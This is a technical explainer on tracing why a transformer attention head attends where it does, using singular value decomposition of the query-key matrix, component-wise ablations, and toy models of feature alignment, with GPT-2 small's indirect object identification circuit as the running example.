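# Finding the smallest subspaces and sets of components that make a transformer's attention head attend

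## What an attention head computes and what feeds it

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector of numbers for each token, and updates those vectors layer by layer to predict the next token. Its attention heads move information between tokens. Each head copies information to a destination token from source tokens, which can be the destination itself or any token before it. The head computes a weight for each source token that determines how much it copies from that token.

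It is easy to read too much into a grid of these weights, called an attention map. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount how researchers first took such maps as explanations of a model's output, until others drastically altered the attention patterns and got the same predictions. A map also doesn't show what made a head attend where it did. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the cause in low-dimensional content that earlier parts of the model write into the two tokens. Their method needs only a little linear algebra, and an example with two-dimensional vectors can show nearly all of it.

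### A test sentence and a test model

Much of the work on this problem uses the indirect object identification (IOI) task, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*. A model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. "John", which appears twice, is the subject. The paper's prompts come from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects, and the two names can appear in either order in the opening clause.

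They studied GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one feedforward block (MLP), which processes each token separately. Each token vector has 768 numbers, and each head works in a smaller space of 768/12 = 64 dimensions (the head dimension, R). The model is tiny by present standards, but it is good at the task. Across 100,000 prompts, it favoured the indirect object over the subject 99.3% of the time. On average, the indirect object's logit (its raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities) was 3.56 higher than the subject's, which amounts to odds of about 35 to 1.

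Wang and colleagues attributed most of this behaviour to 26 heads. The ones nearest the output, which they called name mover heads, attend from the final "to" back to "Mary" and copy the name into the prediction. Averaged over prompts, the name movers put a weight of 0.59 on the indirect object. One of them is head 9 of layer 9, counting both from zero, written (9, 9). For this head, the problem is to find what in the vectors at the destination, "to", and the source, "Mary", makes the head attend to "Mary", and which earlier parts of the model supplied it.

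### The residual stream as a sum

The running vector that the model keeps for a token is that token's residual stream. It starts as the embedding, a stored vector for the word plus one for its position. Every attention head and every MLP then reads the current vectors, computes an output of the same length, and adds it on. No component overwrites the vector. When a head in some later layer reads the destination token, the vector x_d it finds there is therefore

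x_d = o_1 + o_2 + … + o_m

where o_c is what upstream component c added at that token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out this view of the transformer. They also pointed out that the heads of one layer, which textbooks usually describe as stacked together and multiplied by one large matrix, are equivalent to independent heads that each add their own output. That is what allows us to write one term per head.

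For head (9, 9), the upstream components are the embedding, 9 × 12 = 108 heads and 9 MLPs, so the sum has 118 terms, apart from constant bias vectors. It excludes the other heads of layer 9 because heads in the same layer run in parallel. A vector that a layer-0 head wrote is still a term in the sum nine layers later, even if another component has since written its negative and the two cancel.

In GPT-2 small, the residual stream passes through a layer norm before it reaches a head. The layer norm subtracts the vector's mean, divides by a measure of its size, and applies a learned scale and shift. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, fold everything except the division into the neighbouring weights, which leaves the model's output unchanged. For the division, they multiply every term of the sum by the factor that the layer norm actually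 applied to that token, so the sum stays exact for that prompt. Once we remove terms, using the same factor is a slight idealisation, because a shorter vector would have received a different one.

### From two vectors to a score and a weight

A head has two weight matrices for deciding where to attend, W_Q and W_K, each of size 768 by 64. It multiplies the destination vector by W_Q to get a query of 64 numbers and the source vector by W_K to get a key of 64 numbers. The dot product of query and key is the attention score:

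score(d, s) = x_d^T W_Q W_K^T x_s = x_d^T Ω x_s

The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the whole product comes out as a single number. The matrix Ω = W_Q W_K^T is the head's QK matrix. Elhage and colleagues write it as W_Q^T W_K, because they store the weights the other way round. Ω has 768 rows and 768 columns, but since it passes through a space of 64 dimensions its rank is at most 64. It is generally not symmetric, so a pair of tokens gets a different score if they swap roles. (GPT-2 small also adds constants to its queries and keys. One can absorb these into the token vectors and keep the formula as it stands.)

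The score is linear in x_d when x_s is fixed, so substituting the sum for x_d splits the score into one term for each upstream component: o_1^T Ω x_s, o_2^T Ω x_s, and so on. These terms add up to the score exactly. The same decomposition works for x_s when x_d is fixed.

To get from scores to weights, the head divides each score by √R, which is 8 in GPT-2 small, and applies the softmax function across the source positions open to the destination token, meaning itself and everything before it:

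weight(d, s) = exp(score(d, s)/√R) / Σ_j exp(score(d, j)/√R)

The weights are positive and add up to 1. Without the division, the scores would grow so large during training that the softmax would pass back almost no gradient, as Kadem and Zheng note. For example, Franco and Crovella (2024) report that head (8, 6) gives one token pair a score of 28.1 and a weight of about 0.83. Dividing the score by 8 gives about 3.5, and the exponential of that is about 33.5. A weight of 0.83 then means that the exponentials at all the other source positions add up to only about 7.

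Adding the same amount to every score in the row multiplies every exponential by the same factor, so the attention weights do not change. A component can therefore raise the score of "Mary" a lot without affecting the attention on "Mary", provided it raises the other tokens' scores equally. Any method that traces attention back to its causes has to account for this, which softmax makes difficult because the weight, unlike the score, does not split into a sum over components.

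### Splitting the score by direction

The score also splits in a second way, by direction. The tool for this is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites any matrix as a sum of very simple ones:

Ω = σ_1 u_1 v_1^T + σ_2 u_2 v_2^T + … + σ_R u_R v_R^T

The u_k are vectors of length 1, all perpendicular to one another, and so are the v_k. The singular values σ_k are non-negative numbers, sorted from largest to smallest. Multiplying by x_d on the left and x_s on the right gives

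score(d, s) = Σ_k (x_d·u_k) σ_k (v_k·x_s)

Each term multiplies three numbers: how far the destination vector extends along u_k, how strongly the head weights this pair of directions, and how far the source vector extends along v_k. If either vector is orthogonal to its direction, the term is zero.

Suppose a head works on vectors of just two numbers, and its Ω has the rows (6, 4) and (8, −3). The decomposition is

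- σ_1 = 10, with u_1 = (0.6, 0.8) and v_1 = (1, 0)
- σ_2 = 5, with u_2 = (0.8, −0.6) and v_2 = (0, 1)

The first piece, 10 u_1 v_1^T, has the rows (6, 0) and (8, 0). The second has the rows (0, 4) and (0, −3), and the two sum to Ω. Let the destination vector be (2, 1) and the source vector (3, −1). Multiplying them with Ω directly gives a score of 55. Using the SVD, the first term is 2 × 10 × 3 = 60 and the second is 1 × 5 × (−1) = −5, which also add up to 55. So the first pairing produced all of the attention score, and the second reduced it slightly.

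Splitting the score by the entries of Ω instead of using the SVD would give four products here (36, −8, 24 and 3) and 768 × 768 in GPT-2 small, because it pairs every coordinate of one token with every coordinate of the other. The SVD pairs each query-side direction with exactly one key-side direction, which leaves 64 terms in GPT-2 small. It also gives us the head's query space, spanned by the 64 directions u_k, and its key space, spanned by the 64 directions v_k. Any part of the destination vector in the 704 dimensions outside the query space has no effect on the score. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) argues that these directions often line up with the features a model represents, which is another reason to use them.

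### Removing part of what a component wrote

Ablating a component means removing its contribution to see what changes. The simplest version, zero ablation, sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results. They argued that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may depend on the average output as a constant offset. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts, so that only the information specific to the prompt is removed. Their reference prompts had the same form but used three unrelated names.

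Both versions act on everything the component wrote. One can instead remove only the part that lies in a chosen subspace. A subspace is the set of all sums of multiples of a few chosen directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two give a plane. The projection of a vector onto a subspace is the point of the subspace closest to it. For a single direction u of length 1, the projection of o is (u·o)u, or u u^T o in matrix form. For several perpendicular directions, the projection is the sum of the projections onto each one. Subtracting the projection from o removes everything along the chosen directions and leaves the rest of o unchanged.

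In the small example, suppose that two upstream components wrote the destination vector (2, 1) between them. Component A wrote (4, −3) and component B wrote (−2, 4). The score of 55 then splits both by component and by direction:

| | Along u_1 | Along u_2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which wrote (4, −3) | 0 | −25 | −25 |
| B, which wrote (−2, 4) | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Both | 60 | −5 | 55 |

Ablating B completely changes the destination vector to (4, −3) and lowers the score from 55 to −25. The projection of B's output onto u_1 is (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting only that projection changes the destination vector to (0.8, −0.6) and lowers the score to −5. This causes most of the fall while leaving B's contribution along u_2 untouched, so we know which part of B's output the score depended on. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*,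 treat one component's output along one singular direction as the smallest piece they can remove.

The subtraction amounts to a zero ablation inside the subspace, so the objection that zero is arbitrary is still partly valid, but it now applies to a few directions rather than a whole output. The arithmetic above describes a local intervention, which changes only the input of the head under study. Franco and Crovella distinguish this from a global intervention, which changes the upstream component's output and so can affect every later component that reads it.

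### Why inspecting the writes is not enough

We can't answer the question about head (9, 9) by noting which upstream components write into its query or key space, because nearly all of them do, as Franco and Crovella explain in their 2024 work. Some overlap is expected, since a vector pointing in a random direction in 768 dimensions has on average a twelfth of its squared length in any given 64-dimensional subspace, and a component would need a special arrangement to miss the subspace entirely. Measuring the size of the contributions doesn't help much either. In the table above, component A wrote the longer of the two vectors, all of it inside the query space, and it lowered the score. When Franco and Crovella used all 64 directions to compute the contributions of upstream heads to the name movers (9, 9) and (10, 0), many heads had high values, and the four that Wang and colleagues had identified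 as important to the name movers' queries did not stand out. Earlier studies mostly avoided this problem by using activation patching, which swaps in activations from a run on a different prompt. But patching requires a suitable second prompt and many runs of the model, and it can be hard to tell from the result which part of a vector carried the information. Franco and Crovella instead asked whether a few directions inside the query and key spaces account for the score on a given prompt. If so, one could disregard whatever the upstream components write along the other directions.

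## Stating the problem: which removal would stop the attention

*Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, the poster for Franco and Crovella's 2025 paper, formulates the search for what makes a head attend as the attention-causal communication problem. For a head that attends to the pair (d, s), the problem is to find the smallest set M of upstream components and the smallest subspace C such that the head would not have attended to the pair if the components in M had not written into C. Both M and C must be minimized, and shrinking one can enlarge the other.

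"Had not written" refers here to a local intervention. We take the vectors that arrived at the head under study, subtract what the components in M wrote into C, and leave every other term unchanged.

### Removing content from the destination or from the sources

The score depends on two vectors, so there are two places from which to remove content. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, define a removal for each. (This is the February 2026 preprint of *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*.) Let o_{c,j} be what component c wrote at token j, and let P_C be the matrix that projects a vector onto C. A destination-side removal is

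x′_d = x_d − Σ_{c in M} P_C o_{c,d}

score′(d, j) = x′_d^T Ω x_j, for every source position j ≤ d

Only the query changes. All the source vectors stay the same, including the destination token's own vector when it is used as a source. The new query changes every score in the row, so we have to recompute the softmax over the whole row to find the new weight on s.

A source-side removal is

x′_j = x_j − Σ_{c in M} P_C o_{c,j}, for every j ≤ d

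score′(d, j) = x_d^T Ω x′_j

Now the query stays the same, and every source token loses what the components in M wrote into C at that token. The amount can differ between tokens, but M and C are the same for all of them.

We remove a component's contribution from every source, even when the question is about one, because removing it from that source alone can give the wrong answer. In the earlier example, the head's Ω has the rows (6, 4) and (8, −3), the destination vector is (2, 1), and the source s has the vector (3, −1) and a score of 55. Suppose there are two other source positions, a token t with the vector (2, −1), which scores 35, and the destination itself, which scores 45. After division by √2 and the softmax, s has a weight above 0.99. Now suppose that component A wrote the same vector, (4, −3), into all three tokens. This adds 65 to each score, so it doesn't affect the weights.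 If we removed A's contribution from s alone, the score of s would drop to −10 and the attention would vanish, and we would wrongly conclude that A had caused it. Removing the contribution from all three tokens gives scores of −10, −30 and −20 and leaves the weights unchanged.

Each attention decision therefore has two answers, one on the destination side and one on the source side, and removing either should be enough to stop the attention. For head (9, 9), the destination-side answer is some content at "to" without which the head would not have attended to "Mary". The source-side answer is some content that distinguished "Mary" from the other tokens.

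### One head's attention and the model's answer

Both removals are counterfactuals about a single attention weight. Franco and Crovella accordingly claim that the features they look for have a provable causal relationship to attention patterns. What the head copies from "Mary" depends on other weight matrices, which neither removal changes. Even if head (9, 9) stopped attending to "Mary", the model might still answer "Mary", because other name movers also attend to that name.

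The positions that receive the most attention can differ from those that most affect the output. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports an example from number theory, in a model that reads a sequence of coefficients indexed by whole numbers. Positions 11 and 13 received the most attention across all layers. In activation patching, however, position 31 had the largest effect on the output although it received almost no attention, position 13 came second, and position 11 was not among the top ten. A correct account of why the heads attended to position 11 would therefore explain little of that model's output. A separate experiment is needed to test whether a signal that makes a head attend also affects the answer.

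### When a head no longer attends

A head never gives a source token a weight of exactly zero, so the problem needs a cutoff for what counts as attending. In their work on singular vectors, Franco and colleagues write that no strict threshold defines attending, but that the weight should at least exceed 1/d, where d is now the number of source positions. Each source would get a weight of 1/d if the head spread its attention evenly.

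Franco and Crovella used a much stricter rule in 2024. They counted a head as "firing" on a source token if it gave that token more than half of its attention, so a head could fire on at most one source per destination. They used this rule to choose which pairs to trace. It kept the traces simple, but it excluded any head that divided its attention equally between two names. They also left out attention to the first token of the prompt, because heads normally attend to it when there is no useful information to move.

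For the 2026 method, Franco and colleagues chose a threshold between these two:

τ = k/d

They chose k from the distribution of attention weights. For each model and dataset, they collected the weights from all layers, heads and tokens, multiplied each one by its d so that a uniform weight always equals 1, and plotted the fraction of weights below each value. The curve rises steeply at first, since most weights are close to uniform or smaller, and then bends into a long, flat tail of unusually large weights. The preprint puts this bend, or knee, at about 2.5 in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, and uses k = 2.5 throughout. The other version of the paper finds the knee between 1.5 and 2.5 and sets k separately for each task.

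The choice makes a considerable difference to how much one has to remove. The sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens up to the final "to". Suppose that a name mover gives "Mary" a weight of 0.59 there, which is the average for these heads. If the other scores stayed put, the score of "Mary" would have to fall by the following amounts:

| The head stops attending when the weight falls to | Weight in this sentence | Necessary fall in score |
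|---|---|---|
| one half | 0.50 | 3 |
| 2.5/d | 0.18 | 15 |
| 1.5/d | 0.11 | 20 |
| 1/d | 0.07 | 23 |

Under the firing rule, removing one modest contribution might be enough. Under the uniform-share rule, the removal has to cancel nearly eight times as much, and M or C will usually have to grow. Two studies that report different numbers of components for the same head may therefore differ only in their choice of τ.

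Franco and colleagues admit that their threshold is a heuristic. They chose one rule for all heads for simplicity, say that its effect in other settings is unclear, and leave better rules to future work. The formula gives strange thresholds when there are very few or very many source positions. With k = 2.5, a destination with only two source positions has a threshold of 1.25, which no weight can reach. With 10,000 source positions the threshold is 0.00025, so a head whose weight on a token fell from 0.9 to 0.001 would still count as attending to it. Neither extreme matters much for the final token of an IOI prompt, which has between 14 and 20 source positions in the 2024 dataset. For long documents, a knee measured on short prompts is weak support for any particular k.

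### Why one dimension is always enough

Franco and Crovella list, as one difficulty of the problem, the infinite number of subspaces one could search. Allowing all of them creates another difficulty, because the smallest subspace whose removal would stop the attention then always has one dimension, whatever the head is doing.

To see this for the destination side, let x̄ be the mean of the other source vectors, and define

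g = Ω(x_s − x̄)

The product x_d·g is the pair's score minus the average score of the other sources, a quantity that Franco and Crovella call relative attention. It is positive whenever the weight on s exceeds 1/d. Now remove everything that x_d contains along g:

x′_d = x_d − (x_d·g / g·g) g

The new vector is perpendicular to g, so x′_d^T Ω x_s = x′_d^T Ω x̄, and the score of s now equals the average score of the other sources. The exponential function curves upwards, so the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials. The exponential of s's score therefore can't exceed the average exponential for the other sources, and the weight on s is at most 1/d. This is below any threshold k/d with k above 1, so a single dimension is enough if M contains all upstream components.

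Removing the direction Ω^T x_d from every source token makes all the scores zero, so each source gets a weight of 1/d.

In the small example, the mean of the other two source vectors is (2, 0), so x_s − x̄ is (1, −1) and g is (2, 11). Relative attention is (2, 1)·(2, 11) = 15, which equals 55 minus the average of 35 and 45. Removing g from the destination vector leaves (1.76, −0.32). The scores become 16 for s, 8 for t and 24 for the destination, and the weight on s falls from above 0.99 to below 0.01.

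This argument works for any matrix Ω, even one filled with random numbers, so it doesn't require the model to represent a feature along g. The direction g also depends on every source token in the prompt. If t were (2, −3) instead of (2, −1), g would be (6, 8), even with the same destination and s. Confining C to the head's 64-dimensional query space doesn't help, because g already lies in that space, as does any vector produced by multiplying by Ω from the left.

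If the subspace can be chosen freely, the search can also select the wrong component. A wrote (4, −3) into the destination vector and B wrote (−2, 4). A's share of the relative attention is (4, −3)·(2, 11) = −25, so A lowered the attention to s, and ablating A completely leaves the weight on s above 0.99. But subtracting only A's part along the unit vector (0.96, 0.28), which is 3 × (0.96, 0.28) = (2.88, 0.84), changes the destination vector to (−0.88, 0.16) and the scores to −8 for s, −4 for t and −12 for the destination. The weight on s falls to about 0.06, below the uniform share of a third. This solution has one component in M and one dimension in C, so no solution can be smaller, even though the component it selects lowered the attention to s.

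What happened is that the chosen direction split A's output into two pieces with opposite effects, one adding 15 to the relative attention and the other subtracting 40, and we removed only the first. One can do this to almost any vector. For a component that wrote o, the best single direction lies halfway between o and g, and removing the part of o along it lowers relative attention by

½(|o||g| + o·g)

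where the bars denote length. This is positive unless o points exactly away from g, and it grows with the length of o. A component that wrote a long enough vector can therefore pass the test even if it contributed nothing.

The remedy is to fix the candidate directions before looking at the prompt. In the small example, the singular directions are u_1 = (0.6, 0.8) and u_2 = (0.8, −0.6). A wrote nothing along u_1, and what it wrote along u_2 lowered relative attention by 25, so no removal from A alone can stop the attention. B's part along u_1 raised relative attention by 20, which is more than the total of 15. Removing that part gives s a weight below 0.001, so the solution to the restricted problem is M = {B}, with C the line along u_1.

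Franco and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that a head's singular vectors reduce an open-ended search to a discrete set of candidate features. A small set of directions is then no longer guaranteed to exist, so finding one tells us something about how the head relates to its input. It doesn't by itself prove that the directions are features, and a component can still have opposing parts along different singular directions. But researchers can no longer tune a direction to the prompt until the component they want passes. A head with 64 singular directions has 2^64 − 1 candidate subspaces, which is far too many to try one by one, but they are the same for every prompt.

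## Preparing the head: one score matrix and a list of candidate directions

A head has one fixed list of singular directions only if a single matrix Ω gives its scores for every pair of tokens. The formula score(d, s) = x_d^T Ω x_s uses such a matrix, but many models compute scores slightly differently. GPT-2 small adds constants to its queries and keys, Gemma-2 2B rotates them by an amount that depends on each token's position, and Pythia-160M does both. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco and colleagues move these operations out of the score formula and into the token vectors, so each head has one Ω and needs only one singular value decomposition.

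### Folding the biases into the token vectors

Let b_Q and b_K be the constants, or biases, that the head adds to its queries and keys. The score is then

score(d, s) = (x_d^T W_Q + b_Q^T)(W_K^T x_s + b_K)

We want a vector c_d that has the same effect as the query bias when we add it to x_d, which means that c_d^T W_Q must equal b_Q^T. In GPT-2 small this is a system of 64 equations with 768 unknowns, so it has many solutions. The shortest one comes from the pseudoinverse of W_Q,

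W_Q† = (W_Q^T W_Q)^−1 W_Q^T

This is a matrix of size 64 by 768 with the property W_Q† W_Q = I, where I is the identity matrix. Setting c_d = (W_Q†)^T b_Q gives c_d^T W_Q = b_Q^T W_Q† W_Q = b_Q^T, as required. With c_s = (W_K†)^T b_K on the key side, the score becomes

score(d, s) = (x_d + c_d)^T Ω (x_s + c_s)

For example, a head whose queries are single numbers might have W_Q = (3, 4) and a bias of 10. The destination vector (2, 1) then gives a query of 10 before the bias and 20 after it. The formula gives c_d = (1.2, 1.6). Adding this to the destination vector gives (3.2, 2.6), which produces a query of 20 without any bias.

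The key-side constant c_s adds the same amount to every score in a row, so the softmax cancels it. The query-side constant c_d adds c_d^T Ω x_j to the score of source j. This amount can vary between sources, so a head can prefer certain tokens whatever the destination contains. None of c_d comes from upstream components, so it remains even if we remove all their outputs.

Franco and Crovella (2024) handled the biases differently. They appended a 1 to every token vector and gave Ω one more row and column to hold the biases. This also yields the correct scores, but the singular vectors have 769 entries and no longer lie in the residual stream. To isolate what a token contained along some of these directions, they projected the extended token vector onto them and dropped the last entry of the result. This method has two problems that the pseudoinverse avoids. The shortened directions are generally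 not perpendicular to one another, and the result includes some content from the appended 1 instead of the token.

### Moving the rotation into the token vectors

Many recent models use rotary position encoding (RoPE). It splits the numbers of a query into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and turns that point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Keys get the same treatment, and each pair of coordinates turns at its own speed. If Θ_p is the matrix that performs the rotation for position p, the score is

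score(d, s) = x_d^T W_Q Θ_d Θ_s^T W_K^T x_s

Turning forward by d steps and back by s steps is the same as turning by d − s steps, so the head has a different score matrix, W_Q Θ_{d−s} W_K^T, for each distance between the two tokens. According to Franco and colleagues, the 2025 method used these matrices directly. A prompt of 20 tokens therefore requires 20 decompositions per head. The method also gives each source token its own set of candidate directions, but a source-side removal needs one subspace C that applies to all source tokens.

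The pseudoinverse solves this problem too. Let

M_d = W_Q Θ_d W_Q†

M_s = (W_K^T)† Θ_s^T W_K^T

Then

score(d, s) = (x_d^T M_d) Ω (M_s x_s)

Multiplying x_d^T by W_Q gives the query, and Θ_d rotates it. W_Q† then converts the rotated query back into a vector of the original length, one that would have produced this query without any rotation. The conversion loses whatever x_d contained outside the head's query space, which has no effect on the score anyway. Because every step is linear, we can transform each upstream component's output separately, and the transformed outputs still add up to the transformed token vector. For a model with biases as well, one adds the constants first and then rotates:

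score(d, s) = (x_d + c_d)^T M_d Ω M_s (x_s + c_s)

Here the key bias no longer cancels in the softmax, since the rotation makes its effect depend on the position of the source.

All of this assumes that W_Q and W_K have full column rank. If W_Q had rank 63 instead of 64, there would be queries that no token vector could produce, and a bias or a rotation might lead to one of them. Even a full-rank matrix can shrink some direction so much that inverting the matrix magnifies rounding errors. The condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest, measures this risk. Franco and colleagues found that it was below 1,000, and usually much lower, for all the query and key matrices of GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. Inverting a matrix with a condition number of 1,000 loses about three decimal digits of precision, and 32-bit arithmetic has about seven, so the identities hold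 well enough in these models.

The rewritten formula gives exact scores, but in a rotary model this doesn't guarantee that the singular directions of Ω are good candidates. x_d contributes x_d^T M_d u_k along u_k, so the relevant direction in the original token vector is M_d u_k, which changes with position. The same content at two positions can therefore fall on different singular directions. In *SVD-Attention*, Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026) decompose the same matrix to measure how much of its capacity each head uses. They treat Ω, the matrix for distance zero, as a stand-in for the whole family of position-dependent matrices. They note that the rotation happens inside the head's own space, so a head reads from the same query and key spaces at every distance. That supports using the 64 directions as a set, but it doesn't guarantee that any single direction keeps its meaning across positions.

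Their experiment with the rotary model Llama-2-7B also leaves this open. They deleted the directions that looked least important by a measure based on Ω. Doing so in layers 8 to 11 raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, only from 5.47 to 5.58, but doing so in layers 4 to 7 raised it to 8.11. Sanyal and colleagues argue that a bad stand-in would have done damage in both sets of layers. But the quality of the stand-in could also vary between layers.

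### A model in which both features and directions are visible

Linear algebra doesn't guarantee that a head's singular directions correspond to anything meaningful. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco and colleagues study when they do. They define a feature as a direction that represents a property of a token, such as being a name. They assume that token vectors are sums of features, and that a head attends to a pair of tokens because the destination token contains one feature and the source token contains another.

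Franco and Crovella argued in 2024 that, for a vector x on the query side and a vector y on the key side, the rank-1 matrix of a fixed size that gives the highest score is the one built from x and y. A head that learns to respond to x and y might therefore develop a term σ u v^T with u along x and v along y. The argument is only suggestive, because real tokens mix many features, and the head has to respond to one mixture and ignore another.

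To study that case, Franco and colleagues built a small model that learns the features and the head's weights at the same time. In the basic version there are 20 features, each a direction in a space of 10 dimensions. Each token contains a random selection of them at random strengths between 0 and 1, and its vector is the sum of those features multiplied by their strengths. The training minimizes two losses:

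total loss = reconstruction loss + λ × attention loss

The reconstruction loss is the model's squared error in recovering all 20 strengths from the token vector. It penalizes interference, where one feature's presence distorts the reading of another. The attention loss compares the head's attention weights with target weights, which the researchers set by choosing which pairs of features should attract attention and how strongly. The number λ sets the balance between the two losses.

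Without the attention head, the features formed ten pairs, one per dimension, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. This arrangement is isotropic, meaning that the features spread equally in all directions. The researchers then added a head and trained it to attend when the destination contained one particular feature and the source contained another. After training, Ω had a single large singular value. Its query-side direction pointed along the first feature and its key-side direction along the second. These two features had also become perpendicular to all the others.

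A larger run had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs of interest, with target strengths declining from 26 to 7. All 40 features in these pairs aligned with singular directions, and the singular values followed the order of the targets. The alignment held when λ, the number of features, the head dimension and the number of source tokens varied. It failed only when features appeared in fewer than about 4% of tokens, which left the head with few examples of the pairs it was supposed to learn.

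The runs with several pairs all used different target strengths for different pairs, which favours alignment between the features and the singular directions. When two singular values are equal, any two perpendicular directions in the corresponding plane give an equally valid SVD, as long as the query and key sides rotate together. Two features that matter equally to a head could therefore span the right plane without either matching a singular direction.

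### What the theorem proves

The main theorem covers one pair of interest and features that don't change during training. Let the x_i be the features that can occur in the destination and the y_i those that can occur in the sources, and let x_1 and y_1 be the pair of interest. Define

Σ_X = x_1 x_1^T + x_2 x_2^T + … + x_N x_N^T

and Σ_Y likewise. These matrices record how the features spread over the available directions. Theorem 1 states that the trained head's matrix is

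Ω = α (Σ_X^−1 x_1)(Σ_Y^−1 y_1)^T

where α is a positive number. This matrix has rank 1, so it has just one pair of singular directions. They point along Σ_X^−1 x_1 and Σ_Y^−1 y_1, which Franco and colleagues call the whitened features.

A small example shows what whitening does. Suppose that a destination can contain x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (0.6, 0.8), and that the head should respond only to x_1. If it read along x_1 itself, a token containing only x_2 would also register, with a value of 0.6. Here Σ_X has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and Σ_X^−1 x_1 = (1, −0.75). Scaled to length 1 this is (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to x_2. The head now ignores x_2 completely, and its singular direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the feature it detects. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

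If the features are isotropic, Σ_X and Σ_Y are multiples of the identity matrix, so whitening only changes a vector's length. The singular directions then point exactly along x_1 and y_1. Franco and colleagues state this as a corollary.

In the proof, the matrix in the theorem is the score matrix of a reference head, and a second head is trained to reproduce the reference head's attention weights. Two rows of attention weights are identical only if their scores differ by the same constant at every source. Subtracting one source's score from the others removes that constant. If the remaining differences agree for all random mixtures of features, and the features cover every dimension, the two heads' score matrices must be equal.

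So the whitened directions enter the proof as part of the target. The proof uses this target because no other matrix comes closer, in the least-squares sense, to scoring α for the pair of interest and zero for every other pair of features. By the theorem, this matrix is also the only optimum of training on attention weights alone.

The whitened direction is the better one to remove when we look for a cause of attention. In the example, a token that contains both features is (1.6, 0.8). Subtracting its projection onto (0.8, −0.6) leaves (0.96, 1.28), a multiple of x_2, and the head's reading falls from 0.8 to zero. Subtracting its projection onto x_1 leaves (0, 0.8), and the reading overshoots to −0.48 because this also removes part of x_2. However, the gap between 0.8 and 1 makes the whitened direction harder to interpret.

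### How several features come to align

Singular directions are perpendicular to one another, so several features can match them only if the features are nearly perpendicular too. Franco and colleagues attribute the features' being nearly perpendicular to the reconstruction loss, since perpendicular features don't interfere with one another. Another theorem confirms this for a small case with two features on each side, a fixed Ω, and a first pair that has already aligned. In the best solution, the second key-side feature is perpendicular to the first if it can be without raising the attention loss.

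In a run with 20 features and four pairs of interest, the pairs aligned one after another, starting with the pair with the highest target score. That pair's query-side feature hardly moved during training. Instead, the first singular direction moved towards it and reached its final position around step 1,500. The second singular direction kept shifting until about step 4,000, after which the second feature abruptly turned perpendicular to the first. The directions and features therefore adjust to each other, which can't happen under Theorem 1, where the features are fixed.

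Franco and colleagues also tried a version with rotary position embeddings and 16 positions. Three pairs of features had targets that ignored position, and a fourth had a target that rose and fell with the distance between the tokens. The singular directions of Ω, without any rotation, aligned with all four pairs. Training had placed the three position-independent pairs in slowly rotating coordinates and the fourth in coordinates that rotate at the matching speed. Training can apparently arrange a head's features so that the rotation does little harm to their alignment. Franco and colleagues call this study preliminary, and it covers only short texts.

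### Too many features, and unevenly spread ones

A head with 64 dimensions has only 64 pairs of singular directions, and it may need to respond to more features than that. Franco and colleagues trained a toy head with 5 dimensions on between 5 and 10 feature pairs. The feature pairs with the highest targets still got a direction each, but those with the lowest targets all shared the direction with the smallest singular value. The head couldn't distinguish the pairs that shared this direction, so it could respond to a feature from one pair in the destination and a feature from another in the source.

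An independent toy model suggests that the crowding isn't always so orderly. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained a single head to find the one item in a list that matched a query on two hidden variables, each with several independent coordinates. When the head had at least as many dimensions as the two variables together, it handled each coordinate separately. When it had fewer, coordinates from both variables interacted with one another throughout. The two variables mattered equally for the task, so there was probably no obvious choice of which to give less space. Lee and colleagues leave open how often such crowding occurs in real models. In a head where it does, a singular direction would represent a mixture of features.

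Real features are also far from isotropic. Franco and colleagues estimated the deviation using sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to decompose residual-stream vectors into a large set of candidate features. They took 24,576 such features for each layer of GPT-2 small and computed a deviation that is 0 for a perfectly even spread. The values ranged from 10 to 55. At 10, the features concentrate along some direction 11 times as strongly as they would on average. Their theorem about approximate alignment doesn't help here, because its bound allows even a right angle between feature and singular direction once the deviation exceeds about 0.11 on both sides.

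They therefore tested the effect in the toy model by freezing the 20 features, stretching them along a random direction to produce deviations from 0 to 50, and training only the head. The mean cosine similarity between a feature and the closest singular direction stayed above 0.75 even near the top of the range seen in GPT-2. Multiplying the singular directions by Σ_X, which undoes the whitening, brought them considerably closer to the features. However, 0.75 is not far above chance, because even a random vector in ten dimensions has an average similarity of about 0.6 with the closest of ten perpendicular directions. The experiment also stretched the features along only one direction, and the unevenness in GPT-2 may be more complicated.

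### Signs of alignment in trained language models

Nobody knows the true features of a trained language model, so we can't measure their angles to the singular directions. Franco and colleagues instead tested a consequence of alignment that they call sparse attention decomposition. If the two tokens contain only a few features that matter to the head, and each of these lies along one singular direction, only a few of the terms (x_d·u_k) σ_k (v_k·x_s) should be large. The test uses relative attention (the pair's score minus the average score of the other sources). Franco and Crovella note that relative attention splits into the same kind of terms.

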